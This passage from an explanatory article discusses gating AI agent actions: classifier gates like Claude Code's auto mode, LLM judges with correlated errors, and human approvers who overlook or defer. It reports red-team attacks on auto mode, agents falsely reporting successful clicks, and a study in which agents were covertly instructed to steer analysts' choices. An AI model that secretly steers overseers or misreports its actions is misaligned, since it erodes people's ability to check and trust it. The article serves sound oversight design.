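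It can do this only if it is given the relevant facts. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases for two weeks. Anthropic then improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, including on cases Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now also receives information about whether there is unsaved work before it judges a command that would discard that work. For a payment, the equivalent might be a field recording whether somebody has phoned the supplier.

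A model can also express doubt, which lets an operator choose how cautious the gate should be. Suh and colleagues measured what this achieves for their desktop agent. They ran correct procedures from unexpected starting states, for example with a dialog box in the way, and found 24 steps that the verifier should have blocked. They tried two open models as the judge:

| Judge | Correct runs with at least one wrong block | Wrong steps admitted |
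|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% | 17 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0% | 6 of 24 |

These figures are rough because they come from only 24 steps, but neither judge comes close to what a large payment would need. Both blocked a step only if they gave "no" a probability of at least 78%, so they would have allowed a step they thought was three times as likely to be wrong as right. The limit for the unrecoverable payment of 50,000 was 0.04%.

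If a judge can abstain as well as approve or reject, somebody has to deal with the abstentions. Suh and colleagues use such a judge to assess finished tasks while the agent is still learning a procedure. It abstains when success depended on something that has since disappeared, and they count an abstention as a failure. Together with a second judge, it rejected 69% to 94% of the unreliable procedures, but also 60% to 89% of the reliable ones. During learning, a rejection uses some computing time, because the system revises the procedure and tries again. If a shop used the judge to check actions before they happened, a customer would be waiting for each decision.

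### Two checks that miss the same thing

Suppose two checks each catch 90% of wrong actions. Out of 1,000 wrong actions, the first check misses 100. If the two make their errors independently, the second catches 90 of those, and 10 get through. If the second check misses exactly what the first one misses, all 100 get through, and the operator has paid for it in vain. In general, let $m$ be the share of wrong actions that the first check misses, and $s$ the share of those misses that the second check also misses. Then

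$$\text{share of wrong actions admitted} = m \times s$$

Even if the operator knows that the second check catches 90% of wrong actions overall, $s$ could be anything from 0 to 1. To estimate $s$, she has to try the second check on the first one's mistakes.

An agent and its judge can make the same mistakes. If the agent takes the message about the cracked kettle as a request for money, a judge built on the same model may well read it that way too. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that at its launch in March 2026, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models that could be the agent. Removing the agent's explanations, as Anthropic does, prevents the agent from persuading the judge, but both can still make the same mistake for the same reason.

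Choosing a judge from another company helps, but the judge may still make many of the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the most accurate models shared many errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. These tests mostly used questions with known answers, so they don't give a value of $s$ for payments or emails.

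People and models can miss the same things too. Anthropic's figures for the 1,053 testers make it possible to work out the overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some commands presumably looked harmless to both the testers and auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two of them could explain why the testers refused so few.

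Different evidence helps more than a different judge. Suh and colleagues warn that an agent may report clicking a button when the click missed, and that a judge who trusts the report repeats the error. One of their judges therefore begins with a model that describes what changed between two screenshots without knowing the task or the purpose of the step. On a small set of failures, this judge found the same first mistake as human reviewers in 9 of the 10 cases where the mistake was visible on the screen, and in none of the 6 where it wasn't. Another judge could inspect the files, which would reveal, for instance, that a correct-looking spreadsheet was never saved. For the supplier's new bank account, one phone call would add more than a third model or a second clerk reading the same email.

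### What an approver needs

Adding a person to a good model doesn't always produce a better decision. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program for reading medical images outperformed two thirds of the radiologists. Giving radiologists the program's predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They couldn't tell when to defer to the program and often overruled its confident predictions.

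In another experiment, experts deferred too readily to AI agents. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that three Anthropic researchers gave each of 50 experienced analysts an agent and asked them whether a fictional advice programme for farms was working. Each analyst had to make four choices between two reasonable methods, such as two ways to measure productivity. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one method, picked at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

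The analysts chose the option the agent favoured in 86% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in their explanations, but only 15% credited it. About half thought that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

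Both methods were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The study covered a single task, and the analysts were choosing methods rather than approving payments. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numbers. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, against 36% when the agent favoured something else. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, the effect on the recommendation as a whole was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis.

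Even so, a request for approval shouldn't be mainly the agent's argument for its own proposal. For the crate invoice, the approver should see the old and new account numbers side by side, who supplied the new one, and whether anyone has phoned the supplier. The software should take these facts from the records rather than from the agent's summary.

The form should also offer "I can't tell" as an answer. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Deliberately wrong AI suggestions made them much less willing to say so. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones hardly helped. An approver who feels she must choose yes or no may likewise choose yes when she doesn't know.

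Requests should be few enough for someone to read. Anthropic estimates that reading everything a non-technical employee's agents produce in a day would take half the working day, according to Inc. Russia. If a shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a proper review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take 33 hours, while reviewing the 20 with the most at stake would take 40 minutes. But fewer requests aren't enough, because Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

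Official guidance tends to name whole categories of action that need a person's approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to decide in advance where an agent needs approval. Its examples include irreversible actions such as making payments, sending communications and permanently deleting data. It also warns that people come to rely too much on automated systems, and recommends auditing whether their oversight still works. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, the US university's advice to its staff and students, recommends manual approval for anything hard to undo, such as sending a message or making a purchase.

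Following this guidance literally would bring back the problem of too many prompts. A support agent that sends 500 emails a day would ask for approval 500 times, and by the afternoon the approver would probably be approving emails without reading them. The shop could better serve the guidance's purpose by using templates for routine emails and having a person review only free text about money or safety.

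An approval should also cover only what the approver saw. In Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, an opinion article, an employee confirms her identity and approves a purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Her face scan still proves who she is, but she never approved this order. A gate can prevent the error with a simple condition:

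$$\text{approval valid} = (\text{terms executed} = \text{terms shown}) \;\land\; (t_{\text{executed}} - t_{\text{approved}} \le L)$$

Here $L$ is the lifetime of the approval, for which Tsipursky suggests five minutes for a narrowly defined action. The operator has to decide which terms must stay the same for the approval to remain valid. If the supplier corrects a spelling mistake in the order, asking again would waste the employee's time, but a change of payee, destination or total should cancel the approval. Even with a valid approval, the gate has to recheck the records before the order goes out.

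The approver also needs the authority to refuse. If she can approve a payment with one click but has to explain a refusal to the manager whose payment she has delayed, she will learn to approve. Users may reject so many of Claude Code's plans partly because they can reject one with almost no effort and ask the agent for another. Tsipursky recommends giving approvers a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority.

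An operator can test whether all this works by planting wrong requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers. Twenty would be enough for a first impression. A reviewer as inattentive as those testers would stop about three, and one who catches 90% would stop eighteen. The planted requests must have no effect even if the reviewer approves them, and they should resemble the mistakes the operator fears. A company that pays suppliers, for example, would plant a genuine-looking invoice with one changed account number.
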